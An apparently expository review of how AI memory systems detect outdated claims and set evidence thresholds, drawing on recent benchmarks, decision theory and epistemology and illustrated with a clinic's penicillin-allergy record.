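Gilda and Gilda propose that every piece of evidence for a software design decision carry an expiry date. Once that date passes, the evidence's reliability score falls to 0.1, whatever it was before. The team must then test the evidence again, record a reason for continuing to rely on it, or abandon the decision. In two of their own projects, 20 to 25% of decisions had out-of-date evidence within two months. But expired evidence may still be correct.

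The sudden drop to 0.1 is useful as an alarm but unrealistic as an estimate, because evidence rarely becomes worthless overnight. Expiry dates also miss changes that happen before the date arrives. If a storm damages the pier in July, the ferry may stop running even though its timetable is valid until October. A system can catch some of these changes by linking claims to events. For example, when it learns that a user has moved house, it should recheck her usual route to work.

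### Replacing outdated claims automatically

When a new claim arrives, the system has to identify which stored claim it replaces. Many agent memories use *similarity search*. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar content get similar lists. It then retrieves the stored sentences whose embeddings are closest to the question's. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" are almost identical, so the search is likely to return both.

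Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested whether similarity scores can separate contradictions from restatements. Yadav's company makes MemStrata, the memory system the paper proposes. On 98 pairs of claims, the average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements, because changing one number often alters a sentence less than rewording it does. According to the results section, the AUROC for separating restatements from all other pairs, including unrelated claims, was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The abstract describes the same figure as separating restatements from contradictions. The best threshold found only 10 of the 32 restatements and wrongly flagged five other pairs as restatements.

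MemStrata instead uses a fixed rule. The program breaks a sentence into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service", "port" and "8080". If the store already has a different value for the same subject and relation, the program marks the old claim as superseded and leaves it out of later searches.

Yadav compared this rule with ordinary similarity search on four sets of technical facts. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value this often:

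| Facts that changed | Ordinary retrieval | Replacement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration settings | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 35% | 0% |

Ordinary retrieval did better on software versions, probably because the model could guess that the higher number was newer. When the model could abstain, it gave fewer outdated answers with ordinary retrieval, but it was right only 20 to 43% of the time, compared with 95 to 100% with the replacement rule.

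These tests were small, and their design favoured the rule. Each set had 20 to 30 items, and only one model, with 7 billion parameters, answered the questions. The old and new sentences came from templates and differed only in the changed value. Yadav reports that the program could extract the facts from only about 44% of a messier set of sentences, but he set that test aside as flawed.

Yadav also claims that ordinary retrieval cannot avoid outdated answers "by construction". *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It used facts from the public database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search put an outdated statement first for 53% of questions. But when each retrieved statement showed its year, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56% to 96%, close to the 98% it reached when the store replaced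 old statements. The sentences in Yadav's tests had no dates, and only the order in which they arrived indicated which was current.

Sorting the results by date without showing the dates worked less well. It put a current statement first 93% of the time, up from 46%, but the same model's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. A second model improved slightly, from 61% to 68%. The outdated statements were still among the results, and the models had no information about why the results were in that order.

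A replacement rule also has to identify when two sentences concern the same fact. Murshed tested a rule that matched only exact full names. It put the current fact first 97% of the time when every sentence used the full name, but only 17% of the time when later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching names more loosely, in both the stored statements and the question, raised the 17% to 83%.

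Marking a claim as superseded has little effect if the search doesn't use the mark. Murshed found this problem in Graphiti, a memory system already in use. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated claims, but its default search put a current fact first only 35% of the time. When he changed the search to take the marks into account, the figure rose to 83%.

### When the newest claim should not win

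A rule that always prefers the newest claim assumes claims arrive in the order they became true. If an assistant reads a ferry company's 2023 price list for the first time today, the old price will be the newest claim in its store. The assistant should compare the dates the sources describe, not the dates it read them. *MemTxn* (2026) proposes a newest-wins rule but acknowledges that the rule applies an order in time and does not establish truth.

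Sometimes nothing shows which of two conflicting claims is newer. *MoM* (2026) tested this with two reports that gave different locations for the same object. A store that kept only the last report could be right only by luck. A store that kept both reported the conflict every time, and after a later check settled the object's location, it gave the right one 97.9% of the time.

Murshed's tests did not include retractions. If a newspaper prints "our report that the bridge closed was wrong", a rule that checks only for a new value may find none, and the system will still treat the old claim as current.

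### Changes that nobody announces

People often reveal a change without saying which earlier claim it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions breaking her leg. She never says she has stopped cycling, but an assistant should not suggest a bike route that week. The paper's benchmark has 400 such scenarios, in which the relevant remarks appear among unrelated conversations totalling up to 150,000 tokens.

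The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 16%. Gemini's results depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Type of question | New remark concerns the same matter | New remark has a knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old claim still true? | 92% | 69% |
| Request for help that depends on the current facts | 71% | 55% |
| Request that assumes the old claim is true | 30% | 14% |

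In the last row, a user might ask for a maintenance plan because she "rides a bike every day". When asked directly, Gemini could often recognise that a claim was outdated, but it usually accepted the same claim as part of a request. Testing a system only with direct questions would therefore make it look much safer than it is.

In some of the benchmark's scenarios, the assistant should ask a question instead of answering. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in her boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that she has moved, but she could be on holiday. An assistant that changed her address on this evidence would be guessing, so it should ask where she lives now.

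Chao and colleagues also tested several memory systems. The best of these, LightMem, found the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered more than half of those wrongly. The researchers then built a prototype that checks older claims, including claims on related subjects, whenever a new remark arrives. It raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9% to 68%. Other researchers have yet to confirm this result, but it suggests that systems should look for outdated claims when new information arrives rather than wait for a question.

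Memory systems can also get worse as they accumulate claims. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations covering a week, a month or three months. Its score counts how much of the right information an answer includes, then subtracts points for outdated information. On a 300-point scale, the average deduction for six memory systems rose from 18 points for a week to 29 for three months. In a sample of 25 bad recommendations, 16 resulted from outdated memories. For example, one system suggested a historical biography to a user who had switched from non-fiction to contemporary novels.

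The error rates in *MemOps* are much lower. In long conversations, the models used an outdated value in 1.6 to 3.9% of the relevant cases. The rate was 10.2% for the memory system Mem0 and 13.6% for a search that retrieved single messages. Most of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes one of the other systems tested, so the comparison between products is not fully independent. Users in *MemOps* often state their corrections outright, which probably explains much of the difference from *STALE*. Systems seem fairly good at following an explicit correction such as "my new address is...", but much worse at inferring that an old claim no longer holds.

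### Facts that changed after training

The claims in a model's weights carry no dates. If a town elected a new mayor after the model's *training cut-off*, the end of its training text, the model may name the old mayor without any sign that the answer is out of date. Gilda and Gilda describe a more dangerous case, in which a model judges two drugs safe to take together because its training text predates a regulator's warning.

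Facts that changed shortly before the cut-off can cause the same problem. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training text may contain thousands of pages about the old mayor and only a few about the new one. Murshed asked his two models about the Wikidata facts without giving them any documents. One model gave the value that was current in 2020 for only 9% of the facts, and the other for only 24%. Some of the facts have probably changed again since then, so some answers counted as wrong may have been more recent than the benchmark's.

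An engineer can reduce these errors by telling the model today's date and having it look up anything likely to have changed. She then has to check that it uses what it finds, since models tend to resist correction on facts that change over time.

The date on a stored claim can also be misleading. If an assistant stores "the mayor is Ms Silva" from its weights today, the record will look new, although the evidence may be years old. The store should date the claim no later than the model's training cut-off. If the cut-off was a year ago and half of such facts change within four years, the claim now has at most an 84% chance of still being true.

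### The age of the clinic's evidence

The claim that the patient had a rash in 2009 cannot become false with age because it describes a past event, but the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin can, because many people lose the allergy over the years. The clinic should supersede the allergy claim if the patient lost the allergy, and retract it if the patient never had one. The patient's negative test in 2024 cannot show which of these happened. The assistant can record the result, stop treating the allergy as current, and leave open whether it was ever real.

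The test result has no expiry date, and its age matters less than what has happened since. A reaction to penicillin in 2025 would be a reason to stop relying on the result at once. The assistant should therefore search the record for later reactions and ask the patient about any.

Here, the clinic should not let the newest statement automatically replace older ones. If it did, today's remark that penicillin has never been a problem would replace the test result. The two happen to agree, but a patient who remembered only the rash might say "I'm allergic to penicillin", and the clinic would then discard the test result. The assistant should date such a remark to 2009, when the patient had the rash.

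## How sure must a system be, and should the cost of error raise the bar?

A claim can have good support, no known contradictions and a recent date, and still be false. A system therefore has to decide how probable a claim must be before relying on it. The simplest policy is to accept every claim whose probability is above a fixed threshold, such as 99%. Loui (1986), in *Real Rules of Inference*, calls this the high-probability rule and finds versions of it in several early AI programs, including MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics.

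### Two problems with a fixed bar

Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so a system with a 99% bar accepts "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and the same for every other ticket. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, but the system also accepts that one will. Henry Kyburg described this *lottery paradox* in 1961. Raising the bar to 99.95% solves the problem for this lottery but not for one with 10,000 tickets, and any bar below 100% fails if the lottery is large enough.

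A fixed bar also lets errors accumulate. If 100 independent claims are each 99% probable, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. David Makinson described a related puzzle, the *paradox of the preface*, in 1965. An author who has carefully checked every sentence of a book may still write in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. She has good reason to believe each sentence and also that at least one is false. Similarly, if a travel plan depends on 100 independent stored claims, each would have to be about 99.99% probable for the system to be 99% sure of the whole plan.

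A system can avoid contradictions by admitting claims one at a time and judging each one given those already admitted. Loui mentions this proposal but reports that nobody likes it, because the result depends on an arbitrary order. In the lottery, the system first admits that ticket 1 will lose. Given that, ticket 2 has a 998 in 999 chance of losing, which is still above the bar. The system stops when 100 tickets remain, because the next ticket's chance of losing is then exactly 99%, which does not exceed the bar. It now treats as known that the winner is among the last 100 tickets, although the chance of this is only 10%. An agent memory that uses each admitted claim to judge the next can make the same mistake.

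### How Kyburg and Levi avoid the paradox

Kyburg kept the high-probability rule and gave up the rule that a reasoner who accepts A and accepts B must also accept "A and B". He could therefore accept that each lottery ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. In his system, short conjunctions of accepted claims are often probable enough to accept, but long ones usually aren't.

The drawback is that a program that follows Kyburg can't accept the conclusion of a deduction just because it has accepted the premises. It has to work out the probability of each conclusion. Suppose the bar is 95%. A travel assistant is 96% sure that a museum is open, and 96% sure that if the museum is open, its new exhibition is too. It accepts both claims, but the probability that the exhibition is open could be as low as 0.96 + 0.96 − 1, or 92%, which is below the bar.

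Isaac Levi treated acceptance as a decision that balances information against the risk of error. The reasoner lists the possible answers to a question and keeps an answer open only if

probability of the answer > q × value of ruling it out

The values measure how informative it would be to rule out each answer, and they add up to 1. The number q, between 0 and 1, represents how much risk of error the reasoner will take to gain information. Suppose a flight has a 90% chance of leaving from gate A, 6% from gate B and 4% from gate C, and each answer has a value of one-third. If q is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.1, so the reasoner rules out B and C and accepts gate A. If q is 0.15, the cut-off is 0.05, so she rules out only C and accepts "gate A or gate B".

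In the lottery, each ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning and the cut-off is q/1,000. As long as q is less than 1, Levi's rule never rules out a ticket, and the reasoner accepts only that some ticket will win. But the result depends on the question. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possible answers, so the cut-off is q/2. With q at 0.3, the cut-off is 0.15. Ticket 1's chance of winning is below that, so she accepts that it will lose. An engineer using this rule would have to store each answer with its question. Otherwise, the system could bring back the paradox by evaluating the tickets one by one.

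### Certain for now

In Loui's account, an accepted claim is both "infallible" and "corrigible". It is infallible because the reasoner uses it without qualification, and further evidence for it would not change how she uses it. It is corrigible because she can withdraw it later. A system that treats a claim as known handles it the same way.

A program that treats a claim as known needs a mark, separate from the claim's probability, to show that it relies on the claim. It should also keep the original evidence so that it can reassess the claim when something new arrives. Giving the claim a probability of 1 would not work, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1. If an assistant stored "the flight leaves from gate A" with that probability, no later announcement could change it.

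Some theorists would rather accept nothing and keep a probability for every claim. Loui points out that such a reasoner still has to take its evidence for granted. For example, before the assistant can update its probability for gate A, it has to accept that the departure board shows gate A.

### Letting the cost of error set the bar

A false admission and a false rejection are rarely equally bad. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the loss from a false admission and R the loss from a false rejection, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Admitting the claim then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and keeping it out has an expected loss of p × R. The system should admit the claim if

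(1 − p) × F < p × R

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + R)

Losses of 99 and 1 give a bar of 0.99, and losses of 3 and 1 give a bar of 0.75. If the two errors are equally bad, the bar is 0.5. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so an engineer doesn't have to express them in money or any other unit.

Programs that classify images or documents have long used similar rules to decide when to decline a case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best trade-off between making mistakes and declining cases.

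The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the loss is 99 for admitting a false claim and 1 for excluding a true one, and a model assigns probabilities above 99% to a group of claims of which only 90% are true. The average loss per claim is 9.9 if the system admits them, compared with 0.9 if it excludes them.

A system can often check a claim further before deciding whether to admit it. Suppose the loss is 99 for admitting a false claim, 1 for leaving out a true one, and 0.2 for a check that always settles the matter. Checking is then worthwhile if the claim's probability is between 20% and about 99.8%. If a check adds little loss, the system should therefore require a higher probability before admitting a claim unchecked.

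### Prescribing and filling in a form

The clinic's assistant might use the claim "this patient can safely take penicillin" when helping a clinician prescribe. Wrongly accepting the claim could lead to a dangerous allergic reaction, while wrongly rejecting it would mean the patient gets another antibiotic, which might work less well. If the clinic considers the first error 99 times as bad as the second, the assistant should be at least 99% sure of the claim before treating it as known.

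The assistant might also use the claim to fill in the allergy field on a draft form that a nurse will review with the patient. A wrong entry would take the nurse a few minutes to correct, and an empty field would take slightly less time to fill in. Losses of 3 for a wrong entry and 1 for an empty field would give a bar of 75%. If the evidence makes the claim 95% probable, the assistant should fill in the form. When prescribing, it should not treat the claim as known, but should show the clinician the evidence and suggest a further check.

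The bar for prescribing also depends on the alternatives. If penicillin is by far the best treatment for this patient's infection, a false rejection does more harm. If that loss rises from 1 to 11, the bar falls to 99/110, or 90%, and the same evidence is enough. All these losses are invented, and the clinic has to choose the real ones, because comparing an allergic reaction with a less effective treatment is a medical and ethical judgement.

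The form creates another danger if a different program reads it later. A pharmacy's software might treat "no penicillin allergy" as settled, although the assistant accepted the claim only for a draft that a nurse was going to check.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid considering the consequences of error. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

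Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let the people who use those probabilities weigh the consequences of error. For example, how sure we need to be that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus depends on whether we plan to give it to children or to animals. A scientist who doesn't know how others will use her result cannot choose a level of certainty that suits them all.

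Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis involves accepting a second hypothesis about it. But even a scientist who only reports probabilities has to decide what her data are. In 2000, Heather Douglas gave an example from research on whether a chemical causes cancer, in which experts had to classify unclear slides of rat liver. If an expert counts doubtful slides as healthy, she makes the chemical look safer before anyone calculates a probability.

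Jeffrey's division of labour suits a system that can give its users probabilities, but Rudner's argument still applies to the earlier choices about what counts as evidence. For example, a program that records an ambiguous laboratory report as "negative" exposes everyone who later relies on the record to the risk that it is wrong.

### Do the stakes change what a person knows?

In a 2005 book, Jason Stanley discusses Hannah, who plans to pay in a cheque at her bank on Saturday. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the cheque, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open. But suppose she will miss an important payment unless the money is in her account by Monday. Many philosophers find it natural to say that she now doesn't know, although her evidence is the same. Stanley concludes that what a person knows depends partly on what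 is at stake for them.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar conclusion from a principle about action. They argue that if a person knows something, she can properly use it as a reason for acting. When little is at stake, Hannah can reason that the bank will be open tomorrow, so she can go home now. But she should not rely on that reasoning without checking when the payment is at stake, so by their principle she does not then know that the bank will be open. The view that practical stakes can affect knowledge is called *pragmatic encroachment*.

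*Contextualists* hold instead that the meaning of "know" depends on who is speaking. In the NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, Chen (2025) gives the example of John, who studies reviews and crash tests and says he knows that his new car is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says that he doesn't know this, and that she doesn't either, because she does not fully understand how her part works with the rest of the car. Chen argues that both can be right. Similarly, a motorway can be flat by the standards for roads but not by the standards for laboratory equipment.

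For Chen, a higher standard for knowledge requires a person to rule out more possibilities, not just feel more certain. John might only need to rule out a poor crash-test record, while Jeanine must also rule out unexpected interactions between components. On this view, one purpose of safety regulations is to give regulators and companies a common basis for saying that a system is safe.

Contextualists and Stanley disagree about whose situation matters when we say that someone knows something. Suppose Hannah has little at stake, but her friend Sarah urgently needs the bank to be open and asks whether Hannah knows that it will be. On a contextualist view, Sarah can truly say that Hannah does not know. According to Stanley, Hannah does know, because her own stakes are low. Stakes can also differ between programs. One agent may store a hotel's price for a casual comparison, and another may later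 read it in order to pay.

*Purists* reply that knowledge depends on things such as truth and evidence, and that stakes change only what a person should do. Hannah may know that the bank will be open and still be wise to check, because even a small chance of error could be expensive. If stakes affected knowledge, she could come to know that the bank will be open just because someone cancelled her bill. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment answer that it sounds odd to say "I know it will be open, but I had better check". A purist can reply that this sentence may be true but sounds odd because "I know" normally suggests that no check is needed.

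Both sides agree that Hannah should check when the payment is at stake. An engineer can therefore require more certainty for high-stakes decisions without deciding whether stakes affect knowledge. The engineer still has to decide what the system should store.

### One stored label or a judgement at each use

In one design, the system judges each claim once and stores a label such as "known". Later programs read the label without checking the evidence. This is fast, and every program gives the claim the same status, but the same bar has to apply to every use.

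Suppose a system holds 1,000 claims, each 95% probable. It considers each one once for a decision like prescribing and once for a draft form, with the same losses as before. The expected losses are:

| Policy | Prescribing | Forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label with a 99% bar | 950 | 950 | 1,900 |
| One label with a 75% bar | 4,950 | 150 | 5,100 |
| A separate bar for each use | 950 | 150 | 1,100 |

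For each use, the high bar excludes 950 true claims, at a loss of 1 per claim. The low bar admits 50 false claims, at a loss of 99 per claim in prescribing and 3 per claim on forms. Using the high bar for prescribing and the low bar for forms keeps the false claims out of prescribing without needlessly excluding true claims from forms.

To use separate bars, the system has to store the evidence, or at least a calibrated probability, and judge the claim again for each use. This takes more computation, and two screens may show different statuses for the same claim, which could confuse staff unless each screen shows the bar it uses. A practical compromise is to store the evidence with a narrower label, such as "admissible for draft forms on 7 March". The label shows that a program with a different purpose must reassess the evidence.

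### Graded standards of proof

Courts also require stronger proof when the consequences are more serious, usually without calculating probabilities. A civil claimant often needs to show only that her version is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* applies a similar idea to knowledge, using Carneades, a program for mapping and evaluating arguments. The program shares its name with an ancient Greek sceptic who reportedly accepted convincing impressions in trivial matters but wanted to test them thoroughly in important ones.

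In Carneades, the user can give each argument a weight between 0 and 1 and choose a standard for each claim. The main standards, from weakest to strongest, are:

- *scintilla of evidence*: at least one acceptable argument supports the claim;
- *preponderance of evidence*: the strongest argument for the claim outweighs the strongest one against it;
- *clear and convincing evidence*: in addition, the strongest argument for the claim exceeds a set weight and wins by a set margin;
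- *beyond reasonable doubt*: in addition, the strongest argument against the claim is below a set weight.

Suppose the clinic gives the negative allergy test a weight of 0.8 as an argument for safety, and the 2009 rash a weight of 0.4 as an argument against. For clear and convincing evidence, the clinic requires a supporting weight above 0.7 and a margin above 0.3. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, it requires an opposing weight below 0.2. The claim meets the first three standards but not the last. The clinic could require a preponderance of evidence for filling in the form and proof beyond reasonable doubt for prescribing. The assistant would then fill in the form and refer the prescription to the clinician.

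These standards compare only the strongest argument on each side, so three copies of the same note count no more than one, but three independent tests also count no more than the best of them. The standards make the choice of bar visible but no easier, because someone must still use judgement to set the weights and cut-offs.

The paper counts a proposition as knowledge if an inquiry has proved it, from admissible evidence, to the standard appropriate for that inquiry. New evidence can take that status away. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher considers it senseless to say that someone knows something false. The paper argues that his reasoning shows only that a person who claims to know something must accept it, not that it must be true. Engineers can avoid the dispute by calling such a proposition admissible instead of known.

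### Scoring rules that make guessing costly

Developers can also use the cost rule to test and train language models. Pretraining makes some errors hard to avoid, but the way developers score answers affects whether a model learns to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. The later *Nature* version examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

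Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's probability of being right is above t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The condition p > t is the cost rule with a loss of 1 for failing to give a correct answer.

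*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, under which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score is p − t. The paper notes that such a rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Under ordinary accuracy scoring on SimpleQA, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini averages about −0.56 points and GPT-5-mini about −0.05, because GPT-5-mini often abstained. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that there was no penalty and they should guess, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. It then answered 21.8% of questions correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

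The researchers also tested four larger models with a penalty of 1 point. The table gives average scores without the penalty in the question, with it, and with both the stated penalty and the consistency check in which a model answers twice:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
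| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model. But without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Other tests have found that models respond even less to penalties for error. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and asked them to maximise their expected score. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

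In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that abstention barely changed as penalties rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The results may differ from those of Kalai and colleagues partly because Kalai's team stated the required probability in the question, while Wang and Zhou's team mainly varied the penalty. The choice of models and questions may also explain part of the difference.

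Wang and colleagues then applied the cost rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 points or more. On a scale adjusted for penalty size, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09. However, no model reached zero, the score for always abstaining, probably because the models were overconfident on such hard questions.

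Despite these failures, confidence can still affect a model's decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The model's confidence in its answers was a much better predictor of abstention than the difficulty of the question. The researchers also changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction associated with confidence. Its abstention rate was 66.5% when they lowered confidence most and 7.0% when they raised it most.

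A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain without applying the threshold in its instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that in the same study GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. The questions had four options, so even a random guess would have been right 25% of the time. The wording of the instruction also mattered. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

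Moon tested how much of a model's abstention comes from wording alone, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained 5.5 percentage points *less* often at the higher threshold. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, and their choices still barely followed the threshold. Larger models may do better, but frequent abstention is not enough to show that a model is applying a threshold.

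Training a model with penalties for wrong answers works better than describing the penalties to it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties. With no penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easy ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it learned to abstain on everything. On mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 points reduced another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

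Each of these models learned a single risk tolerance. When the researchers trained one model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, its responses changed in the right direction, but only weakly. A clinic using this method might therefore need one model for draft forms and another for prescribing.

An engineer can avoid this by keeping the threshold in ordinary software. Moon had each model answer every question, and the software released an answer only if its recalibrated P(True) score exceeded the threshold. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, the software released fewer answers (46%, 17% and 4%), and a larger share of those were correct (71%, 82% and 89%). But when Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set on less familiar subjects, the results at the 75% threshold were worse than always abstaining. A clinic that calibrated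 its assistant on general medical questions could set the right threshold for prescribing and still accept too many false claims about its own patients.

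## Do admission tests work when they are built into a system?

A claim can be probable enough for its purpose and still concern the wrong patient or be out of date. A working system therefore needs to combine the tests into one decision and have a policy for claims on which some tests give no result.

### Joining the tests

Liu and colleagues, whose design is still untested, write their seven checks as a single rule:

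eligible = E ∧ K ∧ V ∧ C ∧ B ∧ R ∧ A

The sign ∧ means "and". The letters stand for evidence (E), cut-off date (K), valid time (V), context (C), interpretation (B), rule (R) and authorisation (A). The system may not use a claim as a premise if any required check fails or has an unknown result.

*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* has a similar rule for deciding whether a stored memory may help to answer a question. It checks whether the memory belongs to the right person or project, whether policy allows its use, and whether it is current enough for what the user is asking. Each check returns 1 (yes), 0 (no) or ? (unresolved), and the combined result is:

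- 0 if any check returns 0;
- 1 if every check returns 1;
- ? in all other cases.

This is Belnap's table for "and" without the value *both*. Keeping ? separate from 0 is useful because they require different responses. The assistant should leave out a memory that belongs to another patient, but if nobody recorded whose memory it is, someone may be able to find out.

Two claims can each pass an admission test even though the system should not combine them. Liu and colleagues point out that two valid measurements may come from different devices or periods, so the system must also check that they share a context before it draws a conclusion from both.

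Requiring every check to pass also increases false rejections. Suppose seven checks each block 5% of true claims, and their errors are independent. Only about 70% of true claims (0.95^7) will pass all seven. An engineer who adds a check should therefore measure how many true claims it blocks as well as how many false ones it catches.

### Four outcomes instead of two

Chang and Chang's *TRACE* format gives a system more choices than admitting a claim or discarding it. Before a claim enters lasting memory, a program writes a record of the evidence, the tests and the verdict. The gate then reads the verdict and the list of failed tests, and returns one of four outcomes:

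- *commit*: store the claim for use;
- *commit with a qualifier*: store it with its limits attached;
- *quarantine*: keep it, marked as unproven, with a note of the evidence that could settle it;
- *reject*: keep it out of use, but log the decision and any suggested repair.

The paper's example is an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because students who take lessons score higher. The gate commits the observed link between lessons and scores, with a qualifier. It quarantines the claim that lessons cause the higher scores, because family income could explain both. It rejects the conclusion about funding, which depends on the causal claim. If a later study assigns lessons by lottery, the system re-examines the quarantined claim. If a committed claim loses one of its premises, the system re-examines everything that cites that premise, much as a truth maintenance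 system would.

*TRACE* presents a design and makes no claim about performance. It acknowledges that its gates check whether a record's entries are consistent, not whether they are true. A model that invents a laboratory result and fills in every field correctly could get a false claim past the gates.

### The penicillin claim at the gate

Suppose the clinic builds a gate from the seven checks and the four outcomes. The clinic's prescribing rule permits penicillin if the patient has had a valid negative allergy test and no reaction since. A clinician wants to prescribe today, and the assistant submits the claim "this patient can safely take penicillin".

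| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Can the clinic rely on the 2024 test? | unknown: the record doesn't show whether the patient had taken an antihistamine |
| Cut-off date | Did the system have the result before today's decision? | pass |
| Valid time | Has the patient reacted to penicillin since the test? | unknown: the record shows no reaction, but the patient may have had one elsewhere |
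| Context | Does the result belong to this patient? | pass |
| Interpretation | Does "negative" here mean that the test found no penicillin allergy? | pass |
| Rule | Does the clinic's rule cover this prescription? | pass |
| Authorisation | May this clinician use the record? | pass |

The gate quarantines the claim because of the two unknowns, and lists them as questions. Neither the patient's general remark nor the model's own guess answers them. The gate can still commit the source assertion that the record contains a negative test from 2024, and let the assistant fill in the draft form with a qualifier for the nurse that nobody has confirmed the test.

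The clinician then establishes that the patient had taken no antihistamine before the test. The patient adds that a course of amoxicillin last spring caused no rash and that they have had no reactions since 2024. Both checks that were unknown now pass. If the claim is now probable enough for prescribing, the gate commits it with a qualifier limiting it to today's decision. A pharmacy program that finds the claim next year must run the checks again.

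### A gate that scores support

The clinic's gate works in theory because people supplied the answers. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, tested a simpler gate in which a language model supplies them. When a program extracts a claim from a conversation, the model rates five times how strongly the source text supports it, on a scale from 0 (contradicted) through 0.5 (ambiguous) to 1 (fully supported). The gate admits the claim if the ratings average at least 0.7. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 average 0.76, so that claim would enter the store.

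Zhang and Li built three test sets in which half the claims were false. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the gate reduced the share of false claims in the store from 50% to 1.2% on short synthetic texts and admitted every true claim. On conversations from two existing datasets, LoCoMo and MSC, the share of false claims fell only to 34% and 37%, and the gate admitted just 58% of the true claims from LoCoMo.

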